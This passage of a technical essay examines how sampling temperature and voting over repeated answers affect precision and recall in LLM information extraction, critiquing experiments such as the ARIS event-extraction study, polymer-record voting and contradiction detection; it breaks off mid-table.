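A recent comparison used far more items and found almost no effect. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues wrote 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. A response counted as complete recall if it gave every documented answer and no wrong one, partial if it gave only some, and failed if it gave none or included a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol marked the responses.

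They ran four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, at T = 0 and T = 1, with every other setting fixed.

| Model | Complete, T = 0 | Complete, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.93% | 20.66% | 22.67% | 23.03% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.81% | 16.00% | 26.69% | 27.79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49% | 22.67% | 23.03% | 24.41% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33% | 11.79% | 30.44% | 29.52% |

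Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 points, or five questions. Totals could stay level even if many individual answers changed, so Pan and colleagues also compared the number of questions each model got complete only at T = 0 with the number it got complete only at T = 1. The two numbers did not differ significantly for any model. The failure rate changed by up to 1.4 points and was lower at T = 0 for three of the four models.

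This test, however, measured what the models had learned in training, since they had no text to extract from. An answer that a model never learned won't appear at any temperature. In extraction, the facts are on the page, and the model's errors are mostly about which of them to list. The two tasks are alike in that the right response is a short list. In this test the list usually had two answers, and more than half of the responses at both temperatures left something out. Sampling at T = 1 didn't make the models noticeably more likely to mention the second answer. This is some evidence that omissions can persist when temperature rises, but it is weak evidence about extraction from documents.

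### Which models still have a temperature setting

Developers can no longer choose between T = 0 and T = 1 on many of the leading models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, requests to these models, released in November 2026, should leave out temperature, as well as top-p and top-k, which limit sampling to the most probable tokens. Some temperature values return an error. Developers can't switch off the reasoning mode. The model determines when and how much to reason, and the developer chooses one of five effort levels to control how deeply. For an earlier model in the series, AWS's page *Claude Fable 5* says that temperature must be 1.0 or unset.

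Google deprecated the same three settings for its Gemini models on July 21, 2026. Its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* states that Google's servers ignore them. The earlier *gemini 3 prompting guide* recommended keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values might cause repetitive loops or worse performance, which is close to the opposite of the advice that Ma and colleagues had tested. *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* describes three thinking levels, which set how long Google's most capable model reasons.

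OpenAI's reasoning models generally reject a temperature, but users on the company's forum have reported exceptions. The thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* includes a table in which GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is set to "none", its default. In another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature if the request doesn't mention reasoning, while GPT-5 does not.

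Open-weight models are the main exception. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can set any temperature, as Pan and colleagues did.

Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature sent with a request, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so comparing T = 0 with T = 1 on that model would test the same setting twice. Pan and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for the hosted models they reached through an API, including Claude Sonnet 5. For that model, the figure most likely describes the request and not the sampling. Their comparison of T = 0 and T = 1 isn't affected, because it used only open-weight models.

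A simple check is to ask the model for something with many acceptable answers, such as a random three-digit number, twenty times at T = 0 and twenty times at T = 1. If the answers vary as much at T = 0 as at T = 1, the temperature setting probably has no effect.

When a model's temperature is fixed, developers lose the easiest way to make an extraction more repeatable, but they also can't use the range above 1.5, where GPT-4o's answers deteriorated badly. The effort level changes how much the model reasons before answering, but no formula converts it into inclusion probabilities, so it doesn't replace temperature. The reasoning also varies between requests, so an item's inclusion probability becomes an average over the lines of reasoning the model might follow. Developers can still trade precision against recall by changing the prompt, or by drawing several answers and moving the vote threshold.

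## Event extraction from ten pooled answers: the ARIS experiment

*Reflective Agreement* (Haji, Bethany and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the final list of extracted events still depends on temperature when several answers are pooled. The researchers pooled ten answers from a fine-tuned language model at each of three temperatures, then passed each pooled list through ARIS (Agreement-based Reflective Inference System), which compares it with the output of a second model. The pooled lists varied a great deal with temperature, but the F1 of ARIS hardly changed.

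ARIS credits its steady results across temperatures to agreement between samples, filtering and a final check. Its figures suggest that much of the steadiness came from the second model, which has no sampling temperature, and perhaps from thresholds refitted at each temperature.

### Triggers, arguments and three data sets

An event is something that a text reports as happening. Its trigger is the word or phrase that best marks it, and its arguments are the participants, each with a role. *TextEE*, a benchmark for event extraction (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), gives an example of the event type Justice-Execution. The trigger is "execution", the Agent is "Indonesia", and the Person is "convicts".

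Haji and colleagues scored four things: finding the trigger, giving it the right type, finding the arguments of a correctly found trigger, and giving those arguments the right roles. Most of the evidence about temperature is clearest in the first score, called trigger identification. The trigger's words must match the gold answer exactly. If the gold trigger is "attached" and the model gives "was attached", that counts as one false item and one missed item. A union that contains both versions has one correct trigger and one false one.

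They used three data sets, with the texts divided as in the first of five standard splits that Huang and colleagues provide.

| Data set | Texts | Event types | Test passages | Test events | Test arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIE | Cybersecurity news, long paragraphs | 5 | 218 | 1,268 | 3,531 |
| M2E2 | General news, one or two sentences | 8 | 901 | 174 | 259 |
| MLEE | Biomedical texts, long paragraphs | 29 | 42 | 867 | 826 |

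The ARIS results by temperature are unweighted averages over the three data sets, so the 174 events in M2E2 count as much as the 1,268 in CASIE. Finding ten more or ten fewer triggers in M2E2 changes the average recall by almost two points. Opposite changes in two data sets can also cancel out.

### Two language models and a tagger

The experiment used two small open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 7B. Neither could do the task from a prompt alone. With instructions and one worked example, Llama had an F1 of 0.15 out of 100 for finding triggers in CASIE and 3.8 in M2E2. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness in other models of that period. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 16 examples in the prompt, averaged 35.2 across their data sets, compared with 72.5 for a trained tagger.

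Haji and colleagues therefore fine-tuned both models, training them further on labelled examples. They broke each training passage into exercises of thirteen kinds, such as listing the triggers, choosing the type of one trigger or finding its arguments. The 1,047 training passages in CASIE became 44,137 exercises. On CASIE, ordinary fine-tuning gave a single Llama answer an F1 of 42.6 for triggers and 26.7 for arguments. According to the conference version of their paper, exercises on triggers alone raised these scores to 65.6 and 31.1, and the full set raised them to 65.9 and 44.6.

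Newer work uses other training methods. *EAGER* (2026), for example, trains event extractors by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct output. The scores of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 are therefore mainly of historical interest, but how temperature affected their pooled answers is still worth studying.

The second model in ARIS is TagPrime, which Hsu, Huang and colleagues introduced in *TAGPRIME* (2022). TagPrime labels each word of the passage as the beginning of an item, the inside of an item or neither, and generates no text. A first tagger finds the triggers. For each trigger, TagPrime then adds the trigger and its event type, spelled out in words, to the input and labels the passage again to find that trigger's arguments. The added words make the labels specific to that event.

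Haji and colleagues built their copy of TagPrime on RoBERTa-large, a model that processes text but does not generate it. TagPrime draws no samples, so sampling temperature has no effect on it.

### From ten answers to one list

ARIS goes through four steps.

1. **Pooling.** The language model answers ten times, and ARIS keeps everything that appears in at least one answer. It then drops any trigger or argument whose words don't occur in the passage. The survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025) lists such inventions as a common fault of methods that generate text.
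2. **Agreement.** ARIS compares the pooled list with TagPrime's. If a trigger appears in both, with enough overlap between the two spans of words, it goes into the final list with TagPrime's boundaries. Arguments of a shared trigger go through the same comparison.
3. **Filtering.** Each remaining item comes from only one side. For an item from the language model, ARIS uses the vote share as a measure of confidence. For an item from TagPrime, it uses the highest probability that TagPrime gave to any label for any word in the span. Items with high confidence stay and items with low confidence go.
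4. **Checking.** The language model gets the passage again with the undecided items, and marks each as right or wrong. It does this at a temperature of 0.1, whatever temperature produced the ten answers.

"Agreement" here means agreement between the pooled list and TagPrime. A trigger passes the second step if TagPrime also lists it and fails otherwise, whether it appears in one of the ten answers or all ten. Agreement among the samples counts only in the third step, through the vote share.

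Haji and colleagues call the ten pooled answers a Self Mixture of Agents, or Self-MoA. The name comes from *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model read six answers and wrote a new one from them. The rows labelled Self-MoA in the ARIS results instead show a union of the answers with the invented words removed. Li, Lin and colleagues also varied the temperature between 0.5 and 1.2 and used different mixtures of models. They found that the quality of the combined answer depended more on the average quality of the individual answers than on their variety. Raising the temperature to get more varied samples may therefore make the combined answer worse if it lowers their average quality.

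Haji and colleagues describe the filtering step in three ways that don't quite match. In the main text, only TagPrime's items can enter the list on confidence alone. In the appendix, a high vote share is also enough. The step-by-step algorithm instead averages the two confidences and sends everything below one threshold to the check, without discarding anything. The published thresholds fit the appendix best.

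One example in the paper is a news sentence about Gandhi's murder, in which the assassin fires his gun three times and kills him. The ten Llama or Phi-3 answers contained two triggers, "fired" and "killing", while TagPrime listed only "killing". ARIS kept "killing" and discarded "fired" because of its low vote share. The samples and TagPrime both labeled the assassin as Agent. For the Victim, the samples had "Gandhi" and TagPrime had "man", and the check selected "Gandhi". The gold answer also includes the gun as Instrument, which both the samples and TagPrime missed.

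In another example, the samples add an event that TagPrime missed. TagPrime found only "bombing" in a sentence that reports the death of the prosecutor Alberto Nisman and mentions an earlier bombing. The pooled answers contained "dead", "shot" and "bombing", and ARIS returned "dead" and "bombing", which matches the gold list.

### Scores at three temperatures

Here are the trigger-identification scores for the union and for ARIS. Each F1 is the average of three F1 scores, so it can differ slightly from the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it.

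| Model and temperature | Union: precision | Union: recall | Union: F1 | ARIS: precision | ARIS: recall | ARIS: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, T = 0.9 | 47.0 | 71.2 | 56.5 | 69.2 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| Llama, T = 0.6 | 53.1 | 68.4 | 59.7 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama, T = 0.1 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 77.2 | 71.6 |
| Phi-3, T = 0.9 | 39.0 | 73.5 | 50.5 | 71.6 | 74.8 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3, T = 0.6 | 46.3 | 69.5 | 55.0 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
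| Phi-3, T = 0.1 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 68.8 | 76.0 | 72.0 |

As in the calculated example, the union gains recall and loses precision as the temperature rises. For every 100 gold triggers, Phi-3's union has roughly 102 items at T = 0.1 and 188 at T = 0.9, and only about 13 of the roughly 87 extra items are correct. These counts are approximate because they come from averaged scores. ARIS lists about 110 items at T = 0.1 and 105 at T = 0.9.

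The F1 of ARIS changes by 1.1 points with Llama and 1.7 with Phi-3, and its other three scores also change by less than two points. Haji and colleagues conclude that filtering, agreement and the final check "effectively normalize the varying predictions produced at different temperatures".

### What TagPrime contributes

TagPrime alone had a precision of 76.6, a recall of 65.3 and an F1 of 70.2. It has no temperature, so its scores are the same in every row of the table. A system that ignored the language model's answers and returned TagPrime's list would have the same F1 at every temperature, only 1.4 to 3.6 points below ARIS. A steady F1 is therefore weak evidence that a system makes good use of varying samples.

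The recall figures give a firmer reason to credit TagPrime. ARIS had higher recall than the union in all six rows. Selecting from the samples cannot raise recall above the union's, so TagPrime must have supplied the difference. With Llama, that difference was 5.7 points at T = 0.9, 8.2 at T = 0.6 and 15.9 at T = 0.1. With Phi-3 it was 1.3, 5.1 and 15.2. The colder samples missed more triggers, which lowered the union's recall by 10 to 13 points. TagPrime made up the loss, so the recall of ARIS stayed level or rose slightly.

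High temperature has the opposite problem: the union fills up with false items. Here the filter does have an effect. In an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what that part was doing, Haji and colleagues ran ARIS without TagPrime at T = 0.9, keeping the ten samples and the filter on vote share. Llama's precision rose from the union's 47.0 to 60.9, and Phi-3's from 39.0 to 53.5. Recall fell by 11 points for Llama and 9 for Phi-3.

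The next table compares the resulting F1 scores with those of the other options. The single-answer scores are averages of the results Haji and colleagues report for each data set.

| Method | Llama F1 | Phi-3 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, T = 0.9 | 62.9 | 55.8 |
| Union of ten, T = 0.9 | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| ARIS without TagPrime, T = 0.9 | 60.3 | 57.5 |
| Union of ten, T = 0.1 | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| TagPrime alone | 70.2 | 70.2 |
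| Full ARIS, T = 0.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 |

Without TagPrime, filtering the answers drawn at T = 0.9 gave a lower F1 than lowering the temperature to 0.1 and keeping everything. On triggers, the filtered answers scored lower than a single answer at T = 0.9 for Llama, but 1.7 points higher for Phi-3. On arguments, they scored lower than a single answer for both models, at 42.0 against 44.0 for Llama and 38.5 against 40.1 for Phi-3. Putting TagPrime back raised the trigger score by 12.4 points for Llama and 15.2 for Phi-3.

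This comparison is a little unfair to the filter. The published thresholds are for the full system, where the vote share decides only about items that TagPrime left out, and the best threshold for a vote on everything may be different. It is also unclear what the ablation removed. The table labels this version ARIS without TagPrime, but the text beside it describes the version as lacking TagPrime "or reflection", the paper's name for the final check. If the check was missing too, part of the 12 to 15 points is due to the check.

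The ablation was also run only at T = 0.9, so it can't show whether F1 stays level across temperatures without TagPrime. At T = 0.1 the ten answers would mostly agree, and the filter would have little to remove. The version without TagPrime would then probably score close to the union, at around 62 for Llama and 60 for Phi-3, only about two points above its scores at T = 0.9. So the filter may well keep F1 steady by itself, though ten or more points below the full system. Haji and colleagues could be right about the filter, but they haven't published the scores that would show it.

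With the samples, ARIS found 9 to 12 points more of the gold triggers than TagPrime did alone, at every temperature and with both models, but its precision was 3 to 10 points lower.

Looking at the data sets separately, the gain is much less even. These are the trigger scores at T = 0.9.

| Data set | TagPrime alone | ARIS with Llama | ARIS with Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIE | 72.0 | 70.8 | 69.1 |
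| M2E2 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| MLEE | 74.6 | 73.8 | 74.8 |

Nearly all of the average gain over TagPrime comes from M2E2, the data set with 174 test events. On CASIE, TagPrime alone finds triggers better than ARIS does. ARIS does better with arguments, especially on MLEE, where ARIS with Phi-3 finds arguments with an F1 of 59.2, compared with 48.3 for TagPrime.

Even that gain may partly reflect a weak reproduction of TagPrime. Huang and colleagues, who also used RoBERTa-large, report an average F1 of 81.8 for TagPrime on MLEE triggers across five splits, while Haji and colleagues report 74.6 on one split. For arguments attached to the right trigger, Huang and colleagues' average is 61.4, above the best ARIS result. The different split could explain some of the gap, but 13 points on arguments is a lot. The samples might have added less on MLEE if the tagger had been stronger.

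On M2E2, TagPrime instead scores higher in the ARIS experiment (64.0) than in the benchmark (52.2). Haji and colleagues fine-tuned their language models on 640 of the 4,211 M2E2 training passages, probably the ones that contain an event. They may also have tested only on such passages, though they don't say so. That would have made the task easier, because a passage without events can only produce false items.

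### Thresholds fitted again at every temperature

Haji and colleagues chose the filter's thresholds on validation data, labelled texts kept apart from the test set. For each data set, they compared the confidence of correct and incorrect items, picked a range to search, and took the thresholds with the highest F1. They repeated this for both models and all three temperatures, fitting three thresholds for triggers and three for arguments each time, for a total of 108.

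The next table has the lowest vote share that a disputed trigger needed to avoid being thrown out at once.

| Model and data set | T = 0.9 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, M2E2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Llama, CASIE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3, CASIE | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3, MLEE | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3, M2E2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Llama, MLEE | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

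In the first four rows the threshold rises as the temperature falls, as expected when colder samples agree more. In the last two rows it falls with the temperature. For Phi-3 on M2E2, it drops from six votes out of ten at T = 0.6 to two at T = 0.1. For Llama on MLEE, it drops from 0.55 to 0.10, so an item that appears in only one sample meets the threshold, although it still has to pass the check.

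A threshold may need to fall with the temperature. In the calculated example, a threshold below one half has to do so to keep the same cut-off, and Llama's thresholds of 0.40 at T = 0.6 and 0.10 at T = 0.1 correspond to almost the same score gap. But the full sets of three thresholds are harder to explain this way. On M2E2, Llama's threshold is 0.30 at T = 0.9 and 0.70 at T = 0.1, which no fixed cut-off would give.

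Some of the argument thresholds look more erratic. Llama's threshold on M2E2 rises from 0.50 at T = 0.9 to 0.90 at T = 0.6, then falls back to 0.50 at T = 0.1.

The thresholds for TagPrime's confidence are the oddest, because they change with sampling temperature while TagPrime's output does not. For MLEE triggers in the Llama system, the threshold is 0.00 at T = 0.9 and 1.00 at the two lower temperatures. The final list therefore includes every trigger that only TagPrime proposes at T = 0.9, but at the lower temperatures only those with a probability that rounds to 1 get in on confidence. For CASIE arguments in the Phi-3 system, the threshold is 0.07 at T = 0.9 and T = 0.1, but 1.10 at T = 0.6. No probability can reach 1.10, so none of TagPrime's disputed arguments can get in on confidence at that temperature. These are different rules for combining the two models, and sampling temperature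 is only one possible reason for choosing between them.

Chance may also affect which threshold is chosen. The MLEE validation set has 45 passages, and the M2E2 set has 183 events. On so little data, several thresholds may give nearly the same F1, and a search for the highest score will then pick one of them more or less at random. With ten samples, the vote share also moves in steps of a tenth, so a threshold of 0.55 has the same effect as 0.60.

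The F1 stayed stable across three systems, each with thresholds fitted to its own temperature. Refitting is good practice for someone who has chosen a temperature and has labelled data from the same source, but Haji and colleagues didn't test what happens when a user changes the temperature and keeps the old thresholds. For example, Phi-3's fitted threshold for CASIE triggers is nine votes out of ten at T = 0.1 and four at T = 0.9. Keeping the nine-vote threshold at T = 0.9 would discard every disputed trigger with four to eight votes.

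They also did not test whether thresholds carry over from one kind of text to another, and they list the restriction to one data set at a time as a limitation. Someone with no labelled data would have to borrow thresholds from another data set, and the large differences between CASIE, M2E2 and MLEE at the same temperature suggest that borrowed thresholds could do badly.

### A steady F1 with a changing balance

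The precision and recall of ARIS are less steady than its F1, most clearly in the scores for finding arguments.

| Model and temperature | ARIS precision | ARIS recall | ARIS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, T = 0.9 | 42.9 | 55.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama, T = 0.6 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 49.4 |
| Llama, T = 0.1 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 48.4 |
| Phi-3, T = 0.9 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 48.8 |
| Phi-3, T = 0.6 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 49.4 |
| Phi-3, T = 0.1 | 46.6 | 50.8 | 48.4 |

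When the temperature drops from 0.9 to 0.6, Llama's precision rises by 5.6 points and its recall falls by 4.8, while F1 rises by only 1.2. In texts with 1,000 gold arguments, ARIS with Llama would find about 553 of them and add about 734 false ones at T = 0.9. At T = 0.6 it would find about 505 and add about 535 false ones.

ARIS still varies much less with temperature than the union. With Llama, the union's argument precision rises from 28.0 at T = 0.9 to 39.3 at T = 0.1, while its recall falls from 63.2 to 52.8. The contrast is greater for triggers, where the precision of Phi-3's union changes by 21 points and that of ARIS by less than 5.

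Argument precision in ARIS also doesn't rise or fall steadily with temperature, but is highest at the middle setting with both models. Raising the temperature should push precision in one direction, so the peak probably has more to do with the thresholds. At T = 0.6, Llama's argument threshold on M2E2 jumps to nine votes out of ten, and the Phi-3 system stops accepting TagPrime's disputed CASIE arguments on confidence. Both changes should remove items and raise precision. Haji and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximize F1, which doesn't fix the balance between precision and recall. A developer who needs a particular balance could instead choose the thresholds that give the highest precision while keeping recall above a set level.

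### The run that is missing

The experiment shows that the union's balance of precision and recall depends strongly on temperature for two models, on average over three kinds of text. It also shows that a system with a good tagger and refitted thresholds can hold F1 within two points between T = 0.1 and T = 0.9. The results include no measure of spread, so a different set of ten samples might change the scores by a point or so. The contrast between the union and ARIS is far larger than that, but the differences among the three ARIS scores are too small to recommend one temperature over another.

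It is still unclear whether agreement among samples keeps F1 stable across temperatures. The most useful missing experiment would run ARIS without TagPrime at T = 0.6 and T = 0.1, keep the thresholds from T = 0.9, and specify whether the final check is included. If F1 stayed near 60 for Llama and 58 for Phi-3, the vote-share filter would explain much of the stability, and TagPrime would mainly explain the full system's higher score. If F1 moved as much as the union's does, by 6 points for Llama and 9 for Phi-3, the stability would come from TagPrime, the refitted thresholds, or both. Rerunning this version with refitted thresholds would then separate the two.

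This would cost little, because the expensive part is drawing the ten answers, and Haji and colleagues already did that at all three temperatures.

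## Voting on list items: polymer samples and contradictory sentences

ARIS filtered items by vote share but also relied on a trained tagger, so the effect of voting alone can't be determined from its scores. Two other experiments used only repeated answers from a single language model. Precision rose in the first, where researchers kept the items that recurred across answers. The second pooled every item, and a higher temperature mainly made the lists longer.

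### Counting recurring records

Polymer nanocomposites are plastics with very fine particles mixed in. Khalighinejad and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, read whole research papers and list every material sample in them. Each listed material is called a record here, to avoid confusion with sampled answers, and consists of the plastic, the filler particles and the amount of filler. The papers averaged about 7,000 tokens and six records, though one had 50 records. The reference records came from NanoMine, a database that materials researchers fill in by hand.

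They drew eight answers per paper at T = 0.7 and kept the records that appeared in at least three of them. They chose both numbers on 52 validation papers, then scored the method on 141 others and compared it with a single answer at T = 0. Strict scoring requires the whole record to be right, while partial scoring gives credit for each correct part.

| Scoring and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
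|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, single answer | 44.8 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| Strict, three votes of eight | 51.6 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| Partial, single answer | 64.9 | 43.8 | 52.3 |
| Partial, three votes of eight | 73.5 | 43.8 | 54.9 |

For every 100 records in the reference list, the single answer had about 30 correct records and 37 false ones. The vote had about 31 correct and 29 false, so it reduced false records by roughly a fifth with no net loss of correct ones.

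The binomial formula shows how a filter can do this. If the answers are independent, a record's chance of getting three votes out of eight depends on its inclusion probability as follows:

| Chance of appearing in one answer | Chance of at least three votes in eight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 |

Voting raises a record's chance of being included if its probability of appearing in a single answer is above about 0.2, and lowers it if the probability is below that. The rule therefore works well when most false records appear rarely and most true ones appear at least fairly often. Requiring a strict majority, five of eight, would raise this break-even point to about 0.6 and lose many more true records.

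The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of answers, from one answer at T = 0 to eight at T = 0.7. Khalighinejad and colleagues didn't report a single answer at 0.7 or a vote at any other temperature. Their result is evidence that item voting can raise precision, but not that it makes the balance between precision and recall independent of temperature. For yes-or-no decisions and many answers, the vote-threshold formula puts this rule's cut-off at a score gap of −0.36 at T = 0.7 and −0.51 at T = 1, so the higher temperature would admit less likely records.

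### Choosing the threshold and the number of answers

Khalighinejad and colleagues tried eleven combinations on the validation papers, with these F1 scores:

| Votes needed | 4 answers | 5 answers | 6 answers | 7 answers | 8 answers | 9 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| Three | not tried | 36.0 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 41.8 |

A fixed number of votes gets easier to reach as answers are added, so the rules are easier to compare as vote shares. The five highest-scoring rules all require a share between 0.29 and 0.40. Rules that require half or more scored between 36.0 and 39.9, and those that require a quarter or less scored about 39. A fairly low threshold seems to suit this task, as expected when a model misses most of the records.

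The winning score of 43.4 is probably partly due to luck. With the same three-vote rule, seven answers scored 39.7 and nine scored 41.8, and nothing about using eight explains a peak there. The highest of eleven noisy scores also tends to overestimate true performance. When the researchers resampled the papers, a single answer's F1 had a standard deviation of 4.0 points for shorter papers and 5.7 for longer ones. The gain from voting on the test papers was 2.8 points. Testing both methods on the same papers cancels some of that noise, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact size of the gain.

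The best threshold can be very different for another kind of text. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) treated each proposed correction to a sentence as an item. They drew eight answers at T = 1 from small open-weight models and used development data to choose a threshold for each data set. On web text with few errors, all three general-purpose models did best when a correction needed all eight votes. On a data set whose scoring also rewards fluent rewriting, the best threshold was between one and three votes.

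Goto and colleagues also found that corrections with more votes were more often right. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the web text, switching from greedy decoding to voting with a strict threshold raised precision from 19.8 to 37.9 but lowered recall from 61.5 to 33.1. They judged the result by F0.5, which weights precision more heavily than F1 does, and it rose from 22.9 to 36.9. F1 would have risen only from about 30 to 35.

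Voting on items still helps some newer models. The 180-answer vote in *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, at temperature zero and varied the prompt and the worked examples instead. Compared with one answer per prompt, the vote raised the score for relations between items from 0.310 to 0.370, but the score for entities such as crops and genes only from 0.735 to 0.746. More answers also made the results more repeatable. Across random subsets of the answers, the standard deviation of the overall score fell from 0.016 with one answer per prompt to 0.006 with 15 and 0.002 with 40 or more.

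### Records that no answer contains

With a strict recall of 31.1, the final lists lacked more than two-thirds of the true polymer records. Voting can't add a record that the model never wrote, so records with an inclusion probability of zero would still be missing with more answers or a lower threshold.

In an error analysis, Khalighinejad and colleagues found that the model's predictions lacked 773 of the 1,052 true records. Some compositions appeared only in a graph, and GPT-4 Turbo received only the text of each paper, so no temperature could recover them. In other cases the model confused the filler with a chemical used to treat its surface, or gave a name that the scoring software couldn't convert to the standard one.

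Part of the limit on recall came from the prompt, not the papers. A two-stage prompt, in which the model first listed the materials and amounts and then answered yes or no for each possible combination, raised strict recall to 37.2, compared with 31.1 for the vote, but precision was only 28.4. The model could therefore extract some of the missing records, even though repeating the original prompt rarely produced them.

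A later model showed a similar limit. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, asked Claude 4 Sonnet to flag the wrong cells in 100 public data tables with inserted errors. A single answer at T = 0 had a recall of 0.172 and an F1 of 0.191. Three answers at T = 0.7 had a mean F1 of 0.178, and their majority vote scored the same. The three answers differed from one another, but the model still missed the cells it had missed at T = 0.

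The majority rule made this worse for cells that were only sometimes flagged. Requiring two votes out of three raises an item's chance of inclusion only if a single answer includes it more than half the time, and a model with such low recall probably flags most true errors less often than that. Parmar and colleagues raised recall to 0.441 and precision to 0.685 by adding a second model instance that challenged each flagged cell, which took about six times as many tokens. As with the polymer records, changing the request found items that resampling had missed.

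Stronger models miss less, so voting has less to correct. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes extracting calcium-binding data from journal articles five times with each model. Its majority score counts a field as right if at least three of the five runs had the correct value.

| Model | Lowest run | Average run | Highest run | Majority of five |
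|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 91.2 |

For GPT-5.5 the vote matched the best run, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which run will be best. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the vote was no better than an average run. The researchers separate random errors, which occur in only some runs, from systematic errors, which occur in all five. A vote can fix only the random ones. The majority score covers only the fields in the reference data, so it does not count any false rows the models added.

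Splitting up the input can also recover missing items. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), GPT-5.4's precision on one group of tasks was 50.1 when it processed several papers together and 54.9 when it processed each paper separately. Its recall rose from 48.6 to 54.7.

### Contradictory sentences

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two temperatures with everything else fixed, using GPT-4o and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, both already old by then. The main data set has 449 documents that each contain one contradictory sentence and 442 that contain none. The model had to answer whether the document contradicts itself and, if so, quote the contradictory sentences.

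The researchers call their method self-consistency, but it combines two rules. They sampled several answers (they don't state how many) and took a majority vote on yes or no. If yes won, they returned the union of all the quoted sentences.

| Measure | GPT-4o, T = 0.5 | GPT-4o, T = 1 | Llama, T = 0.5 | Llama, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no answers | 74.4% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 63.0% |
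| Contradictory sentences found | 55.6% | 58.8% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| Precision of the quoted sentences | 22.3% | 20.5% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Sentences quoted per contradictory document flagged | 3.00 | 3.54 | 3.94 | 4.34 |
| Sentences quoted per consistent document flagged | 3.64 | 4.57 | 4.85 | 5.26 |

The yes-or-no results hardly changed, as the calculated example predicts for a threshold of one half. But stable results weren't always more accurate. A single answer at T = 0 was right 68.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 68.1% for Llama. At both temperatures, the vote was more accurate than that single answer for GPT-4o and less accurate for Llama.

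The lists of sentences grew with temperature, as expected for a union. The last row covers consistent documents that the vote wrongly flagged, so every sentence quoted from them is a false item. Multiplying that row's values by the number of such documents gives about 480 false sentences for GPT-4o at T = 0.5 and 570 at T = 1.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the additional sentences are rarely helpful and recommend the lower temperature. GPT-4o found about 14 more contradictory sentences at T = 1, but it also quoted roughly 250 others along with them across both kinds of document. Llama found no more contradictory sentences. Someone who had to catch every contradiction might still accept reading GPT-4o's extra sentences, though there are better ways to get the same gain.

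One of these is to delete the quoted sentences from the document and ask again, repeating until the model finds no contradiction. With GPT-4o at T = 0, this found 63.4% of the contradictory sentences, compared with 53.6% for a single answer, and produced lists of about 6.4 sentences. Then asking the model to pick out the truly inconsistent sentences cut the lists to 2.3 sentences and lowered the share found to 57.1%, with a precision of 28.9%. Tan and colleagues didn't try a vote threshold on the sentences, which would have been the closest comparison with the polymer experiment.

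All the precision figures are lower than they should be because the prompt asks for sentences that contradict each other, but the reference list has only one sentence per document. A perfect answer that quotes both sides of the contradiction would have a precision of only 50%.

### Deciding when two answers contain the same item

Different wordings of one item can split its votes, as with "Halden Steel" and "Halden Steel AS". Khalighinejad and colleagues don't explain how they matched records when counting votes, and the matching rule could matter as much as the vote threshold.

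Suppose a paper describes polystyrene with 5% silica and polystyrene with 10% silica. Eight answers contain these records between them, and each record needs three votes:

| Record as written | Answers that contain it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| polystyrene, silica, 5% | 2 | yes |
| polystyrene, silicon dioxide, 5% | 2 | yes |
| PS, SiO₂, 5% | 2 | yes |
| polystyrene, silica, 10% | 4 | yes |
| polystyrene, silica, 15% | 1 | no |

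Six different answers contain the 5% material, but in three wordings with two votes each. What survives the vote depends on the matching rule:

| Two records match if they have | Final list | Precision | Recall |
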